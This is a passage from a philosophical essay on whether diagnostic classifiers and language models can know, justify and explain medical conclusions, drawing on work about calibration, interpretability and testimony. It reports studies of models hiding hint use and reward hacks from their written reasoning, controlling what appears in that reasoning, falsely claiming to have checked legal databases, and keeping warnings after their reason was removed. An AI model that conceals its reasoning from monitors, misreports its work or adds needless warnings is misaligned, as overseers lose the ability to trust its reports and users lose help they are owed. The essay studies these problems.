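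A classifier's output may be more like a witness's report than a lottery ticket, even if all the classifier does is place Derek's scan in a group of similar scans, most of which came from people with cancer. One could describe a witness in the same way. Enoch and his co-authors point out that if a witness is right 70 per cent of the time, about 30 of every 100 buses she identifies as Blue Buses belong to someone else. Her report still depends on the bus in front of her, in a way that the company's market share does not. Smith similarly denies that testimony becomes purely statistical when an expert attaches an error rate to it.

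It therefore matters what the system responds to. A program that estimates Derek's risk of pancreatic cancer from his age, weight and family history resembles COMPAS, and its output is closer to a ticket, even if the risk is very high. A program that responds to changes the tumour made in Derek's own tissue is closer to a witness. Many real systems could combine the two, and one that seems to read scans may turn out to depend on which scanner took them. *Machine Testimony* (2017) notes that American courts routinely admit the output of complex algorithms, from breath-alcohol tests to systems that diagnose illness. Its title suggests the comparison with a witness, but a court cannot question a classifier that returns only a score, as it could question a witness about what she saw.

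If this is right, neither a high probability nor a link to the individual is enough by itself for an unqualified diagnosis. A risk calculator could give Derek a 99.9 per cent probability of cancer without any link to his pancreas. The scan classifier has that link, but most of its positive results are false when cancer is rare among the patients scanned.

### Stating a probability instead

A speaker who isn't in a position to say "You have pancreatic cancer" can state a probability instead. But "There is a 15 per cent chance that you have pancreatic cancer" is also an assertion, with its own requirements. The knowledge norm requires the speaker to know that the chance is about 15 per cent, while the weaker norms require her to have good grounds for the figure.

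The safest version is about the group, such as "Of every 100 patients whom this system flags at our hospital, about 15 turn out to have cancer." The hospital can support this by counting. A claim about Derek's own chance is harder to support, because it assumes that nothing else in his file would change the figure. If he also has jaundice and has lost ten kilos, 15 per cent is probably much too low, and a clinician who hadn't read his file would lack grounds to state it as his chance. The reference class problem therefore also affects the hedged statement, though a mistake there may do less harm.

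Vaguer hedges such as "possibly" are easier to defend but tell Derek less. They are useful only if the speaker hedges more when its grounds are weaker. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of the wrong answers they examined, compared with 14 per cent for Google's models and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. The researchers did not label correct answers for hedging, so the figures don't show whether any of these models hedges more when it is wrong or just has a cautious style.

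A language model that receives only the label "pancreatic cancer" and the score 0.94 can't properly tell Derek that he has a 94 per cent chance of cancer. The score gives his chance only if about 94 in 100 patients like him with that score turn out to have cancer. To state his chance, the model would need its developers' results from checking this, the cancer rate among the hospital's own patients, and the rest of his file.

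## Whether present systems know their conclusions and grasp the reasons for them

Suppose a hospital's system has everything it needs to work out Derek's chance of cancer, and the chance is very high. On the stricter views, the system may tell him "You have pancreatic cancer" only if it knows this and grasps why his scan supports it. Philosophers used to approach such questions about machines mainly through thought experiments, but some of the evidence is now experimental, because researchers can change a number inside a language model and see what it writes next.

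### Whether a machine can believe its conclusion

On the traditional analysis, knowing something requires believing it, but philosophers disagree about what a belief is. On a representational account, a doctor believes that Derek has cancer if she has an inner state that represents this and guides her reasoning and actions. On a dispositional account, she needs only to behave as a believer would, for example by ordering a biopsy and being surprised if it comes back clear. Daniel Dennett's account is more permissive and lets us call something a believer whenever treating it as one is a good way to predict what it does.

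A scan classifier does poorly on the first two accounts. A tumour in the image changes the classifier's internal numbers, but the classifier uses them only to produce a score. A language model has more of a believer's dispositions. Once it has written that Derek has pancreatic cancer, it can discuss surgery, reject the suggestion that his pancreas is healthy and revise the diagnosis when it receives a biopsy result.

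In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) deny that a language model's text generation amounts to belief. They describe it as a random walk. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one. The procedure does not distinguish true continuations from false ones, because both come from the same distribution. A larger model estimates the probabilities better, but on this view it still has only patterns in text and no representation of the world.

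This is a fair description of how a model produces words, but it leaves open how the model computes the probabilities. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a training objective reveals little about the mechanisms a model develops to meet it. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of Othello games. The model never saw a board or the rules. Li and colleagues also withheld every game with a certain opening, a quarter of all possible games, and the model still produced legal moves in those games.

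Nanda and colleagues then trained probes, simple programs that try to read a particular fact from a model's internal numbers. The probes recovered the state of all 64 squares almost perfectly when they classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. When the researchers changed the model's internal record of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Othello-GPT therefore has an inner state that tracks the board and guides its moves, which is most of what a representational account of belief requires. But Othello is a closed game with perfect information, and even here the model seemed to rely less on its internal board in the last moves of a game.

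Other researchers have looked for a general representation of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that early probes which separated true sentences from false ones could fail when the sentences contained "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced such failures to a second internal direction that responds to negation. By accounting for both directions, they separated simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models do not internally distinguish truth from falsehood. However, a probe may be detecting what people generally accept as true. General acceptance is a good guide to whether Paris is in France, but it can't guide a model on the state of a particular patient's pancreas if nobody has written about it.

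### Knowledge without belief

A system might not need beliefs to know things. In a 1966 paper, Colin Radford imagined Jean, who sincerely says he has never learned any English history but then correctly gives the year Queen Elizabeth I died. He learned it at school but has forgotten doing so. Radford thought Jean knows the date although he isn't confident enough to believe it. If Radford is right, having learned the answer and still being able to produce it can be enough for knowledge.

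Ernest Sosa also explains knowledge in terms of ability. On his account, a belief is knowledge when it is true because of the believer's competence. He compares the believer to an archer, whose shot can hit the target because of skill, or because one gust blew the arrow off course and another blew it back. Sosa writes about beliefs, so applying his test to a classifier's output is an inference, but it gives sensible results. If a classifier flags Derek because it can detect the changes that tumours make in tissue, its success is like the skilled shot. If it responds to the mark left by a hospital's scanner and Derek happens to have cancer, its success is like that of the arrow blown back on course.

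If knowledge doesn't require belief, simple devices may count as knowers. Litmus paper turns red in acid because of what it is made of, and few people would say that it knows anything. One could require that a knower be able to use its result in other ways, such as answering related questions, which litmus paper can't do. But most scan classifiers couldn't do this either, though language models often could.

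Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, grants for the sake of argument that language models' words refer to things in the world, and asks what can correct the models when they are wrong. A model trained only on text benefits from corrections that people made before they wrote the text. If doctors abandoned a treatment because it failed, that failure has shaped the textbooks and, through them, the model. Reynolds calls this *derivative answerability*. *Live answerability* requires that a new discrepancy can affect what the system produces now, for example through a fresh test result or a program that the model can run.

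Reynolds gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A laboratory may support this sentence with an instrument's calibration records and repeat measurements. A language model may produce the same words because reports of this kind usually contain such figures. The sentence has the same meaning and may be true in both cases, but only the laboratory could find out that it is false by testing the sample.

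A language model may lack the standing of the people whose testimony it learned from, but that doesn't show that it lacks knowledge. The author of a textbook chapter on pancreatic cancer examined evidence and can defend or withdraw what she wrote, while a model trained on her chapter can repeat her claims after losing track of whose they were. Yet a medical student who learned the same chapter and forgot its author still knows that the disease is usually found late. The student would go on knowing it without access to new journals, at least until the facts changed. Ongoing correction matters most for keeping knowledge up to date.

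Inheritance also matters much less for a conclusion about a particular case. A model may get the general link between a blocked duct and a tumour from textbooks, but it has to get the claim that Derek has a blocked duct from his scan or his file. A model that receives the scan has evidence about his duct. If it receives only his age and a description of his pain, it may give a diagnosis because that diagnosis is typical of such patients, and it is then in much the same position as the model that made up the figure for lead.

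### Calibration and confident error

A speaker that should assert only what it knows needs some way to tell what it knows. Calibration is one measure of this ability. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers it holds with 80 per cent confidence are correct.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models can judge their own answers. Their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and could estimate how likely their own proposed answers were to be true. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, but this ability carried over only partly to unfamiliar kinds of question. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that later training can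 damage calibration. On part of a standard exam, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points after pre-training, but 7.4 points after further training to prepare it for users.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models state falsehoods confidently partly because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from general principles. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, they argue, a pre-trained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They attribute the persistence of such errors to how developers score models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that abstains.

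Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, so answering pays only above 90 per cent confidence. A hospital could choose a threshold for diagnoses by deciding how much worse a false alarm is than a referral to a radiologist.

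OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of the company's 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. The older, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 52 per cent. The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones, so the older model could have avoided many of its confident errors without being given more facts.

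In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They found that the model declined by default to answer questions about people, and that internal signals for a familiar name switched this default off. If the name was familiar but the model lacked the fact in question, these signals could still switch the default off, and the model made up an answer.

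When a model is trained to guess, some of its true answers will be lucky guesses, which aren't knowledge. The model will state them in the same tone as the answers it had good grounds for. So even if it knows many things, a hearer may be unable to tell which of its assertions express that knowledge.

### What "grasping the reasons" can mean

A system could know that Derek has cancer, by the standards of reliability or competence, without grasping why his scan supports the diagnosis. The idea of grasping the reasons covers several abilities that usually go together in a competent doctor:

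- The right features of the case drive the conclusion.
- The system represents those features as supporting the conclusion.
- The system can report those features faithfully, so that its stated reasons are the ones that produced the output.

Machines can have any one of these without the others, and each needs its own kind of test.

### Whether the right features drive the conclusion

Early warnings that a system may score well for the wrong reasons came from work on image classifiers. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospital systems. About 34 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health. The networks could identify an image's source almost perfectly, partly from small metal markers that technicians place on patients.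 On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, a network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from them, but 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking patients from the first two sources by source alone would have scored 0.861.

A language model that answers medical questions could take similar shortcuts. It might recognise the wording of a famous exam question, or pick the option that usually accompanies certain symptoms. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested for this with questions based on the US medical licensing exam. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was the correct choice for 68 questions. A model that had reasoned its way to the original answer should choose the new option when that answer is missing.

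All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, fell from 63 correct answers to 57. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, fell from 65 to 54, while Meta's Llama 3.3 fell from 55 to 29. The new option itself may explain part of the drop, since Kadavath and colleagues had found that adding "none of the above" lowers accuracy and harms calibration. But the two models trained to reason lost the least, which suggests that dependence on familiar answers isn't a fixed feature of language models.

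*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested newer models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from July 2026. When the models could see the answer options, the best scored 94.7 per cent on the licensing questions, compared with 87 per cent for human experts. The researchers then removed the options and had another language model judge the free-text answers. Across twelve models and three sets of questions, average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent. The two models with specialist medical training lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 percentage points.

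A lack of reasoning doesn't explain the whole drop, because people also find it easier to recognise an answer than to produce one, and a question written for four options can have several defensible answers when the options are removed. But a real patient's case doesn't come with four answers to choose from, so 50.9 per cent may be closer to what a doctor could expect than 82.3.

The same study tested whether models were remembering the questions. Familiarity helped the models, but it didn't account for most of their success. Given only the answer options, the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions. All the models did better on questions they could reconstruct, by an average of 7.4 points when they answered with the options and 14.5 when they answered without them. Yet for every model, 56 to 71 per cent of all the questions were ones it answered correctly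 but could not reconstruct.

Changing a patient's details is a more direct test of which features matter. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 models on linked pairs of medication-safety cases, in which changing a detail made a safety rule either start or stop applying. For example, a model that warns against a drug because it is dangerous in kidney failure should drop the warning if the patient's kidneys are healthy.

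The models were right 57.7 per cent of the time when a rule should start to apply, but only 37.1 per cent when they should withdraw it, and 25 of the 28 showed this asymmetry. The best performer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 48.3 per cent of the linked pairs. Stronger models have come out since, so current systems may do better. But these figures show how a system can give a correct warning without responding to the reason for it. The kidney problem didn't produce the warning if the system would still have given it after the problem had gone.

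Excess caution could explain part of the asymmetry, because developers have practical reasons to train models to warn too often rather than too rarely. But those practical reasons don't make the model's stated medical reason apply to the patient.

### Whether the system represents them as reasons

Even a classifier that responds only to tumours may not represent the tumour as a reason for anything. Hills's account of understanding suggests testing the system's behaviour to see whether it can work out what would have to change for its verdict to be wrong.

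*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Six models each received 150 clinical questions and had to change the facts of each case as little as possible so that a different answer became correct. The counts of failures imply that about a quarter of the 900 attempts succeeded. The most common failure was a medically sensible change that left the answer the same. In 26 per cent of the failures the models changed far more than necessary, and in about 15 per cent they merely restated the new answer without altering the clinical facts.

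A doctor who understood why a scan indicated cancer should be able to say which finding would have pointed to inflammation instead. This is a demanding test, though, because the model must invent a new case as well as judge one. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) found that models also struggled with "what if" questions outside medicine, where they had to follow the consequences of a change over many steps. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models tested, at 64.62. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms determine more of what follows.

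A model's successes and failures in behaviour don't show what is going on inside it, so Beckmann and Queloz base their case for machine understanding on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. They start from the idea, common in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and then distinguish three levels of understanding.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they set this pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The pattern therefore affected the model's output and wasn't merely correlated with the topic.

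*State-of-the-world understanding* connects such concepts into facts, including facts that change, such as the board positions Othello-GPT tracks. *Principled understanding* requires a rule that unifies many facts. Here Beckmann and Queloz rely on an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 positions. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which goes past the end of the clock and lands on 13.

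The network first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. The researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle. To add *a* and *b*, it combined the two rotations, and in effect gave each possible answer *c* a score made up of terms of the form

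cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

for five different values of *k*. Each term reaches its maximum when *c* is the correct answer. With *k* = 1 the neighbouring answers score almost as well. Larger values of *k* separate the neighbours better but also give high scores to some distant wrong answers. Adding the five terms leaves only the correct answer with a high score everywhere.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that this circuit meets philosophers' main conditions for explanatory understanding, because it captures a true principle, unifies many facts and extends to new cases. A sceptic could reply that a pocket calculator also applies a general rule for addition, and nobody thinks it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network found its rule by itself, while the calculator's designers supplied one, but how a device acquired a rule doesn't settle whether it grasps the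 rule. Whether the system can use the rule for other purposes, such as explaining a sum or noticing a mistake, seems more important, and this small network could only add.

An example from Lindsey and colleagues is closer to diagnosis. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The description didn't name a disease, but the findings activated internal features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which in turn activated features for other symptoms of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

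The model thus went from findings to a diagnosis, then used the diagnosis to select what other findings to check for. This looks much more like treating the findings as reasons than producing a bare score does, but it falls short of fully grasping why they support pre-eclampsia rather than gallbladder disease. It is also a single example, and the method reveals only part of what happens in the model.

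Beckmann and Queloz do not claim that language models generally understand what they write. They describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. Some embody principles, while others are memorised answers or crude shortcuts, and there is little central control over which of them prevails. In one example, a circuit correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms can outweigh it when the premises sound absurd. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one of the same form about apples being fruit.

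Showing that a model has the relevant understanding doesn't show that it used that understanding to reach a conclusion about a particular patient. Even if researchers found a circuit in a model that connected a blocked duct to pancreatic cancer for the right reasons, a shortcut might have produced Derek's diagnosis. Finding the circuit therefore wouldn't establish what Carter and Gordon require, which is that the speaker understand why this particular conclusion was reached.

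### Whether the system can report them faithfully

The link between a reason and a conclusion, which philosophers call the *basing relation*, also matters for human knowledge. A juror who has heard conclusive evidence of guilt but votes "guilty" because she dislikes the defendant's face has good reasons for her verdict but hasn't based it on them. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that language models lack a proper link of this kind between what they explain and what they do.

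His evidence comes from two technical tasks in which a model repeatedly adjusted a system, explained each choice and saw the results. In the first, the model tuned a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a computer, and could observe little of what caused the results. Its actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than its explanations were correct. In the second, it adjusted the settings of a machine learning system and could observe much more. There its explanations were correct 30 percentage points more often than its actions succeeded.

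The combined difference of 61 points has a wide margin of error (33 to 91 points) and comes from only two tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader who judged the model by how sensible its reasons sounded would have noticed neither problem.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what led them to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, the reasoning looked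 like an independent argument for the answer.

A model can also misreport its method when no one has tempted it to. Claude models add 36 and 59 using one pathway that estimates the total and others that work out its last digit. Asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This correctly explains why the answer is 95, but it is the method people describe in the model's training texts, not the one the model used.

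Google reported more recent evidence in October 2026, when it published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* by Dragan and Popa together with the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. The evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what its developers wanted. In one small training run, which wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning.

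Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from a run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run without access to the written reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

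Before the pressure took effect, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its hacks, so written reasoning can reveal a good deal. But its faithfulness depends on how developers train the model. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and that nobody had noticed because the relevant test didn't exist when the model came out.

This has an implication for medical software that Google didn't draw. If a developer rewards a model whenever doctors find its explanation of a diagnosis convincing, the model may learn to cite a mass and a widened duct more often, even though the referral letter still determines the diagnosis. The explanations would then be better by the doctors' standards but less faithful to how the model reached the diagnosis.

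### Whether people do any better

People often report their reasons inaccurately too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had any effect.

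Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) showed radiologists mammograms for half a second. The radiologists could tell better than chance which women had breast cancer, even when they saw only the opposite breast, which contained no tumour. Even these experts were responding to something real that they couldn't have pointed to, rather like a classifier that returns a score without reasons.

Carter and Gordon's requirement concerns the evidence for the diagnosis, not how the speaker first came to suspect it. A radiologist who finds the mass and can explain what it shows meets the requirement, even if a vague first impression made her suspicious. Many human experts would fail if they also had to describe accurately the process behind their conclusions, so it would be unfair to demand this of a machine. Claude's false account of carrying the 1 doesn't by itself show that it fails to grasp why 36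 and 59 make 95.

A conclusion must still depend on the reasons given for it. If a colleague convinces the radiologist that the mass is only a fold of bowel, and nothing else on the scan looks suspicious, she will withdraw the diagnosis. Her early impression may have started her search, but the diagnosis now depends on the mass. Both people and machines can be tested for this by removing the stated reason and checking whether they withdraw the conclusion. Many of the models in the medication study failed this test because they kept a warning after the reason for it was gone. Doctors also sometimes repeat warnings out of habit, so a fair comparison would give them the same cases.

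The understanding view therefore sets the same standard for people and machines, but we may need more evidence that a machine meets it. When a medical student answers a few searching questions about a scan, her examiner can reasonably infer that she will manage similar scans, because the examiner knows how people who can answer such questions usually think. The inference is weaker for a language model, which may use a mix of mechanisms and give the same answers from a principle in one case and from a memorised passage in the next.

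Machines are also easier to test than people, because a radiologist cannot forget Derek's scan and read it again with one detail changed. Before telling Derek anything, a hospital can edit the mass out of a copy of the image and run the system again. If the system still returns "pancreatic cancer" with a score of 0.94, its diagnosis did not depend on the mass, however well its explanation describes it.

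## What a hearer can learn from a system that lacks knowledge or understanding

A hospital can check what its system's diagnosis depends on by editing the mass out of a scan, but Derek only hears the diagnosis. It may seem that he can't learn from the system what it doesn't know, because speakers can't pass on what they don't have. *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman, 2019) compares relying on an ignorant speaker to asking a friend who is as broke as you are to pay your bar bill. If the comparison holds, hearers have a reason to demand knowledge from anyone who tells them things, and understanding from anyone who is supposed to help them understand.

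### Whether hearers get only what the speaker has

Philosophers call this sort of rule a counter-closure principle. It reasons backwards, from what the hearer ends up with to what the source must have had. Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, discusses one version for knowledge and one for understanding:

- Knowledge: if a hearer believes a claim solely because a speaker said it, and thereby knows it, then the speaker knows it too.
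- Understanding: if a hearer's beliefs about something rest solely on what a speaker said, and the hearer understands it, then the speaker understands it too.

The word "solely" matters because a patient who has also read his biopsy report could know his diagnosis even if the doctor who told him was guessing.

The best-known counterexample to the knowledge principle is Stella, Lackey's creationist teacher, whose pupils seem to learn about evolution from her although she doesn't believe in it. Paul Faulkner replies that the knowledge still came from people who had it, because Stella prepared her lesson from their work. On this weaker principle, somebody in the chain must have known, but it need not be the speaker. Sebastian Kletzl argues instead that Stella is reporting what the experts say, which she does know, and leaves out "according to the experts" much as a lecturer on Plato leaves "Plato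 says" out of most sentences.

Peter Graham devised a case to test Faulkner's reply. On a field trip, a creationist teacher finds a fossil, correctly works out that the extinct animal lived on that spot millions of years ago, and tells his pupils. He doesn't believe it, and nobody else has considered it, so if the pupils know it, they are the first. Tyler Burge answers that different people already held different pieces of the knowledge. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, worry that the teacher isn't a practising scientist. In their version, one of three devout physicists observes a particle whose existence counts against their religion, and the other two repeat the experiment and approve the paper. None of the three believes the result, and neither does Stella, who teaches it to her class.

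Robert Audi objects to all such cases with a dilemma. If the pupils rely only on Stella's word, they don't know, because she would teach whatever her school required, true or false. If they also have reason to think that the school teaches only truths, they may know, but not solely from her testimony. Carter and Nickel avoid the first half of the dilemma by making physics an optional course in which Stella chooses what to teach.

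Faulkner's reply works for much of what a language model writes. If a model writes that pancreatic cancer is usually found late, many doctors knew this before the model was trained on their texts. But the reply doesn't work for conclusions about a particular case. The doctors who diagnosed the patients in a classifier's training data knew about those patients, not about Derek. If REDMOD flags a tumour that no radiologist has seen, nobody in the chain knew that the patient had cancer, just as nobody knew about the animal in Graham's example.

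Baggio's own example is HealthBot-X, an imaginary medical system without beliefs. Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for over five years, and no specialist can explain why. His partner enters his symptoms, MRI data and history. HealthBot-X suggests he might have stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. His doctors accept the suggestion and eventually confirm it. Baggio argues that this case has the same structure as Stella's. In both, a source without the relevant belief competently processes reliable material, and hearers form true beliefs because of what it tells them. If Stella's pupils gain knowledge, so do Tom's doctors, and Baggio concludes that the knowledge principle is false.

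The conclusion is plausible, but Tom's case is weak evidence for it. HealthBot-X identified the syndrome only as a possibility. Before the antibody test, his doctors may have known only that the syndrome was worth testing for, and afterwards they had laboratory evidence. Baggio replies that they would probably never have thought of the test by themselves. That makes the software indispensable, but their knowledge could still have come from the test. Baggio's other example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, is stronger because it predicted protein structures that biologists had been unable to work out, so no human source could have passed on knowledge of them.

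Baggio also rejects the principle about understanding, partly because of a case by Federica Malfatti. Lilith, who denies that people cause climate change, teaches a seminar on how greenhouse gases warm the planet. On Malfatti's account, Lilith understands the theory but not the warming itself, because she has never made the explanation part of her own view of the world. Her students can make it part of theirs, and then they understand the warming even though she doesn't. Baggio thinks that Tom's doctors similarly gained a basic understanding of his condition from HealthBot-X, and a fuller one from the test.

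Lilith's students, however, receive an explanation they can follow, which a bare diagnosis doesn't provide. Baggio himself denies that understanding is just knowing an explanation. If it were, people could gain understanding from reliable software just by believing explanations they could barely understand. So the source may not need understanding, but the hearer still has to do more than believe the explanation.

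A defender of the knowledge principle could reply that software doesn't testify at all, which is a premise of the testimony gap too. Baggio answers that we can judge a system's statements by whether the system reliably does what it is for, which is how we judge a heart, even though nobody holds a heart responsible. But we can judge a thermometer this way too. Baggio would presumably exclude thermometers because he requires a system to have learned to track the truth, but it is unclear why a hearer should care how a source became reliable.

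This objection doesn't help the defender much, because if software doesn't testify, a principle about testimony can't limit what people learn from it. If software does testify, a reliable system that lacks knowledge may be a counterexample to the principle. Either way, a system's lack of knowledge doesn't show that Derek can't learn his diagnosis from it. Someone who thinks speakers must know what they assert therefore needs a further argument, perhaps that speakers who know are normally the most dependable sources for others.

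### A thermometer or a witness

A mother who reads 39 degrees on a thermometer learns that her child has a fever, although the thermometer knows nothing. She has to use it properly, read the scale correctly and have some reason to think it is accurate, but she doesn't have to wonder whether it is honest. Her reason for thinking it accurate can be second-hand, for example that a pharmacy sold it to her.

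Luck can still prevent a hearer from learning anything. Graham and Bachman report an example of Alvin Goldman's in which all but one of the thermometers in a box are broken and always show 98°F. Someone happens to take his temperature with the working one, which correctly shows 98°F. Goldman thinks this person doesn't learn his temperature, because he could easily have picked a broken thermometer. A patient who happens to pick the one well-tested diagnostic app among dozens of bad ones may be in the same position.

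Someone who relies on a witness has to consider her competence and sincerity. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) explains that Elizabeth Fricker thinks a hearer should ask why the speaker made this assertion on this occasion, and accept it only if the best explanation is that the speaker is sincere and competent. Non-reductionists think a hearer may accept an assertion as long as there are no warning signs. A witness can also answer questions, and hearers can blame her if she misleads them.

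A sincere witness can know something and still fail to pass on that knowledge. Fred Dretske imagines George, who can always recognise a Médoc and knows it is a Bordeaux, but wrongly thinks Chianti is a Bordeaux too. George drinks a Médoc at a party and tells a friend that he had a Bordeaux. Dretske thinks the friend doesn't learn this, because George would have said the same after drinking Chianti. The friend needs a source that would not easily have called the wine a Bordeaux if it weren't one, and an instrument can meet that requirement as well as a person can.

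A scan classifier fits the thermometer model quite well because it does one job and a hospital can test it on a known range of patients. Anyone who relies on it needs reason to believe that it works on patients like Derek, that cancer is common enough among them for most alarms to be right, and that the hospital is still using the version it tested. A chatbot is harder to classify because it answers questions, as a witness does.

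Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, asks whether anyone should trust a chatbot even as much as people ordinarily trust machines. He believes a shop's website, for example, when it lists a product as out of stock. He thinks the witness model doesn't fit chatbots, because sincerity depends on how a speaker's statements relate to their beliefs, and chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense. But he doesn't think a chatbot works like a familiar instrument either. Its accuracy varies with the topic, the wording of the question and the earlier conversation, and its developers may change it between uses, so a user would learn very little from a single percentage for its accuracy.

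Magnus then considers how people usually judge unfamiliar sources online, such as by asking whether the source is an authority. He thinks a chatbot can't be one, because it models only how people talk about the world and so has no concern for whether its statements are true. In 2023, two American lawyers were fined for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked it whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no way of consulting.

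Readers also judge a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, but a chatbot can imitate the style without getting the physics right. Checking whether an answer is plausible helps readers reject absurd ones, but a plausible answer could be a guess or an established fact, and a chatbot may word both the same way.

Another method is to test a source on things the hearer already knows. This works with people because it would be a coincidence if a source's knowledge ended exactly where the hearer's did. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument about values in science and then fail on a closely related but less famous one, the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis. In one answer, it wrongly said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Finally, a hearer can consult several sources, but Magnus thinks that asking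 several chatbots adds little and that someone who also consults traditional sources may not need the chatbot.

Some of this depends on what systems could do in 2023. A model connected to a legal database can now look up a case, and experiments on the internal workings of language models cast doubt on the idea that they represent only what people say. But uneven results on closely related everyday tasks suggest that it is still risky to judge a chatbot by testing it on familiar questions.

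DuVall argues that a language model can count as a credible expert under the right conditions, but not as a credible ordinary testifier. Experts usually have to meet a higher standard, but the claim makes sense if the conditions include evidence about a particular kind of task. A hospital could test a language model on a thousand scans and give its doctors the results, whereas a user who asks about whatever comes to mind has no comparable record. Magnus concludes that people should not trust a chatbot unless they can clearly explain why they do. The doctors could use the test results to explain their trust in the model's diagnoses from scans, but not in everything else it writes.

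### Learning that something is so and understanding why

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart asks when a scientist who learns a fact from a neural network also understands *why* it is true. He bases his answer on what different theories of understanding have in common. The scientist must have an explanation that is correct, at least in its main points. She must accept it, be justified in accepting it, and be able to use it, for instance to work out what would have happened if the facts had been slightly different.

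Beisbart reconstructs what the network gives her as an argument:

1. The information in the input is true.
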